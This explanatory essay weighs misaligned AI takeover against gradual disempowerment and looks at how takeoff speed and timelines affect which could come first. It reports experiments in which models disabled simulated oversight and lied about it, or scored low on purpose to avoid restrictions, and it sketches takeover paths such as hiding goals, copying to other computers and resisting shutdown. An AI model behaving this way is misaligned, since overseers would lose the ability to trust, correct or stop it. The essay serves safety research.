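# Takeoff Speed and Whether AI Takeover or Gradual Disempowerment Should Come First

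## Two ways humanity could lose control to AI

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI describe two main ways people could permanently lose control of their future. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals that nobody intended seize control by force, deceit or both. In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture until people have little influence over any of them. This can happen without any AI system planning it or seizing power. Researchers disagree about which danger deserves more attention, and much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve.

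Both dangers fit the usual definition of loss of control, in which AI operates outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, includes both cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, makes the same distinction but devotes its section on loss of control to the active kind.

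### Misaligned takeover

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses "takeover" as shorthand for misalignment that ends in total human disempowerment. In the usual story, an AI system acquires a goal its developers did not intend, hides it, gains the means to pursue it against human resistance, and then acts on it.

The first step can happen by accident. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what the training will produce. Sometimes they reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A system can also draw the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers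 trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The agent in the coin experiment navigated competently to the wrong place. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes misaligned behaviour as unintended but still competent. He compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than one giving a bad presentation. An AI that loses money on the stock market by misjudging a share price is not misaligned in his sense, because it was trying to do the right thing.

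A wrong goal is dangerous because power helps with almost any goal. Money, computing hardware and protection from being switched off are useful whether a system is meant to cure diseases or sell advertising, so a system that plans well has a reason to acquire them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It gets rid of humans, without malice, because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain material for more paperclips.

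Such a system would also have a reason to hide its goal, since developers who noticed it would retrain the system or shut it down. Researchers have seen crude versions of this behaviour in laboratory experiments. Some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would restrict their deployment. These situations were staged, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models which behave this way usually fail in basic ways or get caught. But leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour during testing is weaker evidence than it used to be.

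To gain control, a system with a hidden goal would need several abilities, including carrying out long plans without help, persuading people, copying itself to other computers, and resisting attempts to shut it down. It would also need an opportunity, which depends on what people connect it to and permit it to do. In February 2026, the expert review found that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough, though the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* could cite agents that earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. It described the growing evidence as being about particular component abilities, which falls short of showing that any current system could combine them to take control.

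The last step distinguishes a takeover from an industrial accident. A power-seeking AI would resist efforts to undo the damage, whereas nuclear contamination, as Carlsmith observes, is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

Carlsmith turned this story into an argument with six premises about the years up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands how power works, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. Second, people have strong incentives to build it. Third, it is much harder to build AI that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that would, but still looks attractive enough to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems seek power in these ways and cause more than a trillion dollars in damage. Fifth, the problem grows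 until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. Sixth, this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Because the conclusion depends on every premise, serious doubt about any one of them lowers the overall probability. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, which he called highly unstable and raised to over 10% in May 2022. Other experts disagree widely. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

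### Gradual disempowerment

The idea that people might lose control without anyone seizing it dates back to at least 2019, when Christiano sketched a slow-rolling catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gives the fullest statement of the idea. A peer-reviewed version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

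The paper makes six claims:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, broadly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. Two things keep them on course: deliberate human steering, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' dependence on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
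4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

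The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues apply "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI, using it to mean how well a system satisfies what people want. Explicit alignment comes from mechanisms such as elections and boycotts. Implicit alignment comes from institutions' need for people to run them, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could run without them.

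*Gradual Disempowerment* uses a cup of coffee as its economic example. A consumer in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, logistics workers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, keep a long supply chain going. They serve the consumer because the consumer has money, which comes mainly from being able to do useful work. Payments for labour have made up around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI does the work instead, workers no longer receive most of the income, and unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, producers have less and less reason to make what workers want. The early signs could be misleading, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

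Taxation likewise ties the state to its citizens. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and reasonably cooperative, which gives it a reason to educate them and listen to them. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend on their citizens less. People who pay no tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI profits might end up in a similar position. But oil-rich dictators still need human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, whereas AI could take over much of that work too.

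Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would let this happen because each step makes sense to whoever takes it. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a country that holds back falls behind its rivals. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy coffee again, but they depend for their living on a state that no longer needs them.

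The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich, or get richer, by owning capital or receiving state payments, while their share of influence shrinks. Elections continue, but AI systems draft the laws, advise on them and carry them out. Most economic activity might serve AI operations unrelated to human needs. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because the supply chains they depend on are no longer worth maintaining. The paper treats even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, since humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends.

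All this rests on reasoning about incentives and on historical comparisons, and nobody has observed the complete process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow the process. He expects serious social conflict over AI and thinks it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The objection has some force. Kulveit and colleagues expect regulation to serve mostly as a stopgap and argue that AI-assisted policing could make protest ineffective, but they do not show that resistance would come too late.

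### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a related distinction a year before that paper, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The decisive hypothesis is that existential risk from superintelligent AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events that could wipe out humanity or irreversibly reduce its potential. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to a frog in slowly heating water and to greenhouse gas emissions, which look minor individually.

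Her main illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. She argues that society might survive any one of these problems, but together they make each other worse, until it collapses under a shock it could have absorbed when it was healthy.

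Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment overlap but differ. In Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, visible damage, some of it caused by criminals and terrorists, builds up until some event triggers a collapse. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, needs no trigger and could happen even if crime fell and economic output grew throughout.

### Intent alignment and the alignment tax

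"Alignment" has several meanings, and people who rank these risks differently are sometimes using different ones. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) defined it narrowly: an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The definition covers an AI's motives, not its competence. An assistant who buys apples because they believe their employer likes apples is aligned in this sense, even if the employer prefers oranges. In forum debates, people often call the case of one AI and one person "single-single alignment".

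Gradual disempowerment, at least as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, does not require the failure of intent alignment that a misaligned takeover does. If every company had an AI that faithfully did what its owners asked, and they all asked it to cut labour costs, workers would lose their income and bargaining power even though each system was aligned with its operator. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems is not enough. Carlsmith, who considered a similar argument in 2021, wrote that he would feel substantially better about the situation if single-single alignment were solved. A critic in the Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that the paths without power-seeking AI still depend on misalignment, and finds them much less worrying than power-seeking itself.

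Developers may also face an alignment tax, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* defines as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. The tax can be a later release, a bigger budget or weaker performance, according to the essay *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes*, which traces the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits Christiano with popularising the term. Christiano suggests that developers could be persuaded, or agree among themselves, to accept the tax, or that researchers could find methods that lower it. While it stays high, a careful developer risks losing to a careless one. Competition does similar damage in gradual disempowerment, but there it puts those who keep humans involved at a disadvantage, which lowering the alignment tax would not remove.

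### The dispute over which comes first

Either outcome could be permanent, so a society that prepares for the wrong one may not get a second chance. Researchers, money and political attention are limited, and Kulveit and colleagues observe that deliberate misuse and abrupt action by misaligned AI have motivated most work on existential risk so far. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on which danger would arrive first. Many people in the debate think this depends on the speed of takeoff, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for instance, likens gradual disempowerment to a slow takeoff in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, and adds that it is gradual only compared with the standard takeover scenario.

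## What takeoff speed and timelines measure

People use "takeoff speed" for several different things. Someone who expects a "slow" takeoff may mean that it will last decades, or that it will happen without sudden jumps, perhaps within three years. The debate about which danger comes first involves five separate quantities:

- the timeline, or how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level, such as doing most human work;
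- the duration of takeoff, or how long it lasts from start to finish;
- the continuity of takeoff, or whether AI improves smoothly or in jumps;
- the concentration of takeoff, or whether one system or developer pulls far ahead of the others;
- diffusion, or how quickly existing AI abilities spread into firms, governments and daily life.

### Timelines

A timeline means little without a defined milestone. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, mostly uses the term for AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Other definitions require AI to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, or to automate nearly all AI research.

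The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the difference is that full automation requires employers to adopt the machines, which could take much longer than inventing them.

### How long takeoff lasts

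Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) measures takeoff speed by the time it takes to get from a machine of roughly human-level intelligence to one whose intelligence vastly exceeds that of present-day humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives the simple equation behind this picture:

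Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system starts to supply most of the effort. From then on, each improvement increases the effort available for the next one.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, measures takeoff by economic output instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, output should double over eight years before it doubles over two. Barnett (2020) notes in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* that Christiano defines fast takeoff as the opposite, which leaves out the possibility that output never doubles within a year.

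World output now takes roughly 25 years to double. Doubling it in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. If output doubled over four years and then doubled again in the fifth, while AI went from human level to superintelligence, Christiano would call the takeoff slow and Bostrom would call it moderate.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used an earlier starting point in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. His main measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that adapting the AI and the workplace would be profitable and take less than a year.

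This period ends at about the point where Bostrom's takeoff begins. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that Davidson estimates about three years for the climb from 20% to 100%, then one to twelve months from AGI to superintelligence. The whole takeoff would then last up to about four years, but Bostrom's definition would count only the months after AGI.

From here on, takeoff starts at roughly human-level AI. A fast takeoff lasts up to about a year or two, and a slow one about a decade or more. By these definitions, Davidson forecasts a fast takeoff, although Alexander and others had called the kind of future he models "slow".

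### Smoothness and concentration

Carlsmith separates five ideas that people often combine when discussing takeoff. A fast takeoff is a very rapid rise from one level of AI ability to a much more dangerous one. A discontinuous takeoff is much faster than people would have predicted from past trends. In a concentrated takeoff, one actor, possibly an AI system, ends up with far more powerful AI abilities than anyone else. In an intelligence explosion, AI helps improve AI, and progress becomes explosive for at least some time. Recursive self-improvement is the narrower case in which a particular system repeatedly improves itself.

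None of these guarantees the others. Many companies could advance together along a predictable curve and still reach superintelligence in months. Alexander compares Davidson's forecast to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but very steep.

Continuity is also difficult to measure. One measure, which Barnett takes from the researcher Katja Grace, is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that a sudden advance equals. The result depends on which trend one extends, since someone extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated technological progress in the nineteenth. It also depends on what one measures. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 66 to 200 would feel like a jump because it transforms society, while its rise from 5 to 15, at the same growth rate, produces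 only a minor academic paper.

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a forum post by Raemon, argues that people say "slow" when they mean "smooth". Smooth progress may even be faster, since useful early systems can help build later ones. If AI contributes little to AI research until the end, developers have to do most of the work without its help.

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had an earlier dispute about concentration. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve so quickly that the rest of the world could not control it. Hanson thought no project would get that far ahead, but he also argued that AI could bring rapid change, with the economy doubling in a matter of months. Concentration and duration may still be related. Davidson expects a faster takeoff to leave less time for advances to spread, making someone more likely to gain a decisive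 strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on everyone else.

### Ability and its effects on the world

Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that takeoff speed describes how quickly AI systems' intelligence changes. The metaphor of an "intelligence explosion" encourages people to picture the world blowing up around them instead. Even an exact measurement of takeoff speed would not show how quickly people's lives were changing.

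Sarma also argues that a takeoff lasting hours or days would be less disruptive than one lasting years, because more intelligent systems would act with more insight and skill. He assumes that the systems' designers have given them the right goals, but people who fear misaligned takeover doubt exactly that. His distinction between ability and visible change is sound even without that assumption.

Davidson similarly distinguishes a capabilities takeoff from an impact takeoff. Regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles could keep very capable AI out of much of the economy for decades, making the impact slow. But the impact could be more sudden than the gain in capabilities. In his extreme example, AI has almost no economic effect because of regulation until a misaligned system forcibly disempowers humanity.

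This is one of Yudkowsky's objections to Christiano's test. As Alexander recounts it, governments can delay self-driving cars, but a system capable of destroying humanity would not need their approval. A deceptive system might also hide its abilities until it could win. Economic growth could then look ordinary until shortly before a catastrophe.

Output can also understate AI's ability because thinking alone cannot do physical work, such as building a house. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold without better technology or more physical capital. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a related possibility, in which technical progress is gradual but AI barely affects output until it is almost transformative.

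The forecaster Ajeya Cotra prefers to look at progress in physical technology, such as batteries and robots. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would happen in each calendar year after AI automated scientists' intellectual work. She suspects that many people who worry little about extinction now expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the world. Some of them may also be using an undemanding definition of AGI, which makes their starting point earlier and the takeoff they expect look longer.

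Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when AI first has an ability, when that ability is widely used, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

### Short timelines with a slow takeoff

A short timeline does not imply a fast takeoff, and some people have argued that it makes a slow one more likely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to make the best case for this view without fully endorsing it.

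The case relies partly on "compute overhang", the computing power that developers could use for AI but have not yet used. A large overhang would let them suddenly build much more capable systems. If they use hardware as it becomes available, less remains for a sudden jump later. The post also suggests that companies could coordinate a slowdown more easily while only a handful of Western companies led the field, as was true when the post was written, than after more companies and countries caught up.

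The post accepts that a longer timeline with an equally slow takeoff would be safer. But it argues that developers may have to choose, and that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers could then experiment on powerful systems, governments could respond to real products, and people could learn to live with them. One commenter guesses that a pause might gain six months now but lose three months later. Another thinks time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research. Together, these guesses favour moving faster now, since the three months lost would be worth thirty earlier months and the pause would gain only six.

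Another commenter objects that companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes a model in which worlds with short timelines can have gentler takeoffs, but investing more to shorten the timeline probably makes takeoff faster. That undermines the advice to speed up, even if short timelines and gentle takeoffs often go together.

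Forecasting has a similar complication. *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* argues that, for any given difficulty of building AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner. Davidson agrees, because in a faster takeoff earlier systems have done less to accelerate research. Cotra, however, expects people who forecast slower takeoffs to have longer timelines as well. Both can be true, because early help from AI shortens the wait, but if AI is harder to improve than expected, the wait and the takeoff both get longer.

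### The window

The order of the two risks depends most directly on the window, which is the time between AI that can replace most human work and AI that could take over against human resistance. The window is zero if both abilities arrive together and negative if the ability to take over arrives first. The usual argument that a fast takeoff puts takeover first is, in effect, that the window would be too short for gradual disempowerment.

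The timeline matters less here because it can shift without changing the window between the two levels. If AI reaches both ten years later than expected, the extra decade might help people prepare for either danger, but it would not by itself change which one they faced first.

The duration of takeoff also doesn't determine the length of the window. AI might be able to take over well before it becomes superintelligent. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and persuasion may arrive before AGI. A system with enough of these abilities might be able to take over even if it couldn't do most people's jobs. But better defences, including ones that use AI, could lengthen the window.

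Diffusion also matters, because employers may not replace workers with AI as soon as they can. If the window lasts *W* years and employers take *L* years to hand most work over to AI, people live with AI doing most work for *W − L* years before it could take over. If *L* is at least *W*, there is no such period. The four cases below use invented dates and assume that AI becomes able to take over only at the end of takeoff.

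| Case | AI can do most work | AI does most work | AI could take over | Time replaced before AI could take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, slow takeoff | 2029 | 2034 | 2039 | 5 years |
| Long timeline, fast takeoff | 2060 | 2065 | 2061 | None |
| Fast capability gains, slow diffusion | 2030 | 2055 | 2031 | None |
| Smooth progress completed within a year | January 2032 | 2037 | December 2032 | None |

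With a short timeline and a slow takeoff, people spend five years in an economy that no longer needs most of their work, while they could still defeat an attempted takeover. The length of this period depends on how quickly AI spreads through the economy. Sarma and colleagues note that electrifying American factories raised productivity only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A delay like that would use up the whole ten-year window. But AI can spread through existing computers, and capable systems might help employers install them. If AI took over most work within one year, people would spend the other nine years in an economy that no longer needed most of their work.

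The long timeline with a fast takeoff gives people decades to prepare but almost no time between the two abilities. People might still lose some influence before 2060 if AI gradually took over a large minority of jobs. The window starts only when AI can do most work, so it does not include that loss.

If capabilities rise quickly but adoption is slow, AI might become able to take over in 2031 while most people still have jobs in 2040. An economist looking at employment in 2040 might then conclude that takeoff was slow. Slow adoption could also delay AI's ability to take over, by giving AI systems less access to money, machinery and weapons. But AI would replace people before it could take over only if the time between being able to do their work and being able to take over grew longer than the delay in adoption.

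A smooth takeoff that finishes within a year gives people hardly any more time than a sudden jump would. They might get some warning beforehand, as AI became able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, then half. But Davidson counts work as "readily" automatable even if employers would need up to a year to reorganise, and by then this takeoff would be over.

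## The argument that a fast takeoff puts takeover first

Put briefly, the argument that a fast takeoff leaves no time for gradual disempowerment sounds like a claim about speed alone. Written out, it has five steps:

1. The window between AI that can replace most human work and AI that could take over is short.
2. AI that could take over will probably be misaligned, and it will try.
3. Gradual disempowerment becomes irreversible only after AI has been displacing people for years.
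4. So takeover comes first.
5. The risk that comes first deserves priority.

The argument needs both of its premises about speed. The length of the window depends on how quickly AI improves, while how long displacement takes depends on how quickly economies, governments and cultures change once AI can do people's work. A two-year window would be too short for gradual disempowerment if it took 20 years for people to lose their influence for good, but long enough if it took six months.

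The premise about misalignment is mostly separate from takeoff speed. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out which combinations of failures could cause an accident. In this tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions. Superintelligence through repeated self-improvement has to be possible, someone has to build the AI that starts the process, and attempts to contain it have to fail. People also have to fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI has to fail to adopt safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones.

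A fast takeoff could make some of these failures more likely, for instance by leaving less time to test the containment, but it would not guarantee them. An AI that became superintelligent in a week but had safe goals would not seize control.

Without the premise about misalignment, the argument shows only that gradual disempowerment would still be incomplete when AI became able to take over. AI might never use that ability. People would then live alongside systems that could do all their work, and gradual disempowerment could still run to completion, however long that took.

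The argument's last step is a strategic judgement that takeover deserves priority because it would come first. One reason for this is that a successful takeover would make any preparation for later dangers useless. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests another reason, that people might be able to deal with gradual problems as they emerge, whereas it could be too late to prevent a takeover by the time the danger was obvious. But priority also depends on how far extra work would reduce each danger.

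### Who has made the argument, and who has conceded its force

Yudkowsky described an extreme version in 2021. His main forecast was that the economy would keep growing at about 5% a year, with no period of explosive growth, until everyone suddenly died and AI turned the world into paperclips. If he is right, AI won't have time to replace people gradually, because it will be able to defeat them while the economy still looks ordinary.

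Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, put a broader version of this argument to David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Wiblin suggested that gradual disempowerment might not happen because an intelligence explosion would first lead to an AI takeover, a coup by humans or a disaster that kills everyone. Of these, only the AI takeover requires misaligned AI. A small group with obedient AI could also seize power before gradual disempowerment was complete, so a fast takeoff does not by itself favour misaligned takeover.

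Duvenaud replied that he is still very worried about sudden loss of control. He thinks the most likely future starts with some gradual disempowerment, after which developers fail at alignment or a much faster takeover occurs. For example, people might lose touch with the state while AI comes to run much of the military, and someone could then stage a coup without having to persuade any soldiers. He said the paper's point was that people could end up in a similar position even if nobody ever seized power suddenly.

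On this account, the two dangers are partly stages of one process. Some disempowerment comes first and makes the takeover easier, but it is still reversible when the takeover happens. The five-step argument leaves out this possibility because it treats the two as separate processes, one of which finishes before the other.

Duvenaud made a more direct concession in an online discussion of the paper. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could cheaply align each AI system with the people directing it. Duvenaud replied that the paper was largely about what would happen during a sustained period of technological unemployment without breakthroughs in alignment or cooperation. In that period, he wrote, civilisation would serve people's interests less and less well, and they would find this hard to resist. He added that arguing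 for faster change would be "a good objection to the plausibility of this scenario".

Duvenaud was conceding that the scenario depends on having enough time. The concession is limited, because he did not say that change would be that fast or that AI would be misaligned. He added that the misalignment of civilisation might still be a second alignment problem for people to solve.

### The order of events in *AI 2027*

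*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, shows what a short window might look like. By late 2026 in the story, AI has started to take jobs but has also created some. Junior software engineers are struggling, people who can manage teams of AI agents earn a lot of money, and 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at every task.

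Scott Alexander, a co-author, summarised the later dates in *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI passes human level around the middle of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028, and most of the economy runs on AI by about 2029.

Suppose that AI can replace most human work when it passes the human level and can take over when it becomes superintelligent. AI would then be able to take over about eight months after it could replace most human work. Employers would not hand over most work until about a year after that, so most people would still have jobs when AI became able to take over.

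The pace of this story does not determine how it ends. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote two endings from roughly the same starting point, and AI improves quickly in both. Misaligned AI takes over only in the "race" ending. In the "slowdown" ending, as the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts, the leading company discovers that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down.

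The same distinction appears in a smaller episode set in January 2027, when the company's safety team finds that its newest model might be able to escape, copy itself to other computers and survive there without help. The team's tests measure this ability, but not whether the model would want to use it. Faster progress brings such abilities sooner, but the premise about misalignment concerns what the AI would do with them.

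The dates were never firm. The scenario's website explains that 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI when the scenario came out, and that the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later. They also thought that the progress they had described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. They have since revised their forecasts in both directions:

- One revision, covered in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, put AI that can code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.
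- In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and changes to its model made takeoff somewhat slower.

Delays of this size would not reverse the order of events. If everything happened at 70% of the scenario's pace, the eight-month window would last a little over 11 months, and employers would also take longer to hand over most work. At one-fifth of the scenario's pace, the window would last more than three years. Whether that was long enough for gradual disempowerment would depend on how quickly society changed, which cannot be inferred from a forecast of AI progress.

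### Whether mass unemployment would come before superintelligence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, also expects a short window, but for a different reason. In February 2026, a podcast host asked him whether AI could take over 80% of salaried jobs within a few years. Byrnes said he would bet against it, though without great confidence. He expected "catastrophe or utopia sooner than job loss". Borrowing a comparison from Yudkowsky, he said that asking how superintelligence would affect the job market is like asking how the moon crashing into Earth would affect US-China trade.

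Byrnes's argument depends on what kind of AI could do most jobs. He says large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, get most of their ability from imitating what people have written. He thinks they are good at anything similar enough to their training data, and that most everyday software qualifies. But he doubts that they can keep inventing new concepts and building on them, as humanity has done for thousands of years.

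Byrnes expects that a different kind of AI, one that learns more like a human brain, will eventually be able to do every human job. It would also be powerful enough to transform or destroy the world, so there would be no long period in which AI had replaced most workers but could not yet take over.

On this argument, the window would be short even if AI doesn't improve quickly from now on. The new kind of AI could be decades away and the window would still be close to zero, because the same invention would bring both abilities.

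Byrnes also thinks that this kind of AI would be more ruthless than language models, which supports the premise about misalignment. Someone who accepts his view therefore has reason to accept both premises. If language models came to do most jobs while remaining obedient, both premises would lose support. Byrnes did not rule this out, saying he did not know whether the remaining gaps in language models' abilities would soon close. Those abilities have grown quickly since the interview.

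The podcast's host shared Byrnes's fear of a takeover but expected events in the opposite order. Coding agents had impressed him so much that he thought language models could cause a wave of unemployment while people otherwise lived fairly well. He expected that about two years later, AI would discover what it still lacked and begin to improve itself rapidly.

He then suggested that, on Byrnes's view, unemployment above 10% or 20% would mean that a takeover was close. Byrnes would not commit to a figure. He said AI might take jobs that require little new thinking, and the economy might be slow to replace them. In that case, high unemployment would be weak evidence about how soon AI could take over. Low unemployment would not be reassuring either, since in both *AI 2027* and Byrnes's forecast most people still have jobs when the danger arrives.

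### An illustrative model

A simple model can show how much each premise contributes to the conclusion. Its inputs are illustrative round numbers rather than estimates. Barrett and Baum did not assign numerical probabilities in their fault tree because too many of the inputs were highly uncertain, but they thought the tree could still help people communicate about the risk and decide what to do.

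The model starts when AI becomes able to replace most human work. The chance that people become irreversibly disempowered before AI could take over is:

p = g(1 − e^(−W/τ))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *W* is the length of the window in years.
- *g* is the chance that people would eventually become irreversibly disempowered if the window never closed.
- *τ*, the Greek letter tau, is the average number of years this would take in the cases where it happened.
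- *e* is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The part in brackets is the share of those cases in which people pass the point of no return before the window closes. It is zero if there is no window, about 63% if the window lasts *τ* years, and close to 100% if it lasts much longer.

If people have not passed that point, AI takes over with chance *m*. This combines the chances that the AI is misaligned, that it tries to take over and that it succeeds. The overall chance of takeover is:

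(1 − p)m

If AI does not take over, people may still lose control gradually afterwards. The chance that they do so, given that they have avoided both dangers until then, is *h*. The overall chance of this later disempowerment is:

(1 − p)(1 − m)h

The five-step argument assumes a small *W*, a large *τ* and a fairly large *m*. If its conclusion is that takeover is the more likely danger overall, it also needs a small *h*, but none of its premises is about what happens after the window closes.

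Duvenaud's comments suggest what *g* and *τ* depend on. He considers it an open question whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. If rival states in an arms race each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a way out, or they might use such elaborate bargaining strategies that they never settled. The better AI makes people at cooperating, the lower *g* should be.

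*τ*, the time until people can no longer regain control, could be much shorter than the time until they become poor. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the early years might look very good for the average person, with cheaper goods and much better services. He expects people to compete with machines for land or power only after the economy has doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce again. That could take a long time, but people might lose the competition for political power sooner.

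Suppose *g* = 0.3, *τ* = 10, *m* = 0.3 and *h* = 0. With a one-year window, the chance of gradual disempowerment is 2.9% and the chance of takeover is 29%. With a ten-year window, the chances are 19% and 24%. The table shows these results and some variations, with *g* and *τ* unchanged. Its column for gradual disempowerment includes both the early and the later kind.

| Case | *W* | *m* | *h* | Gradual disempowerment | Takeover | Neither |
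|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short window | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.9% | 29% | 68% |
| Long window | 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 19% | 24% | 57% |
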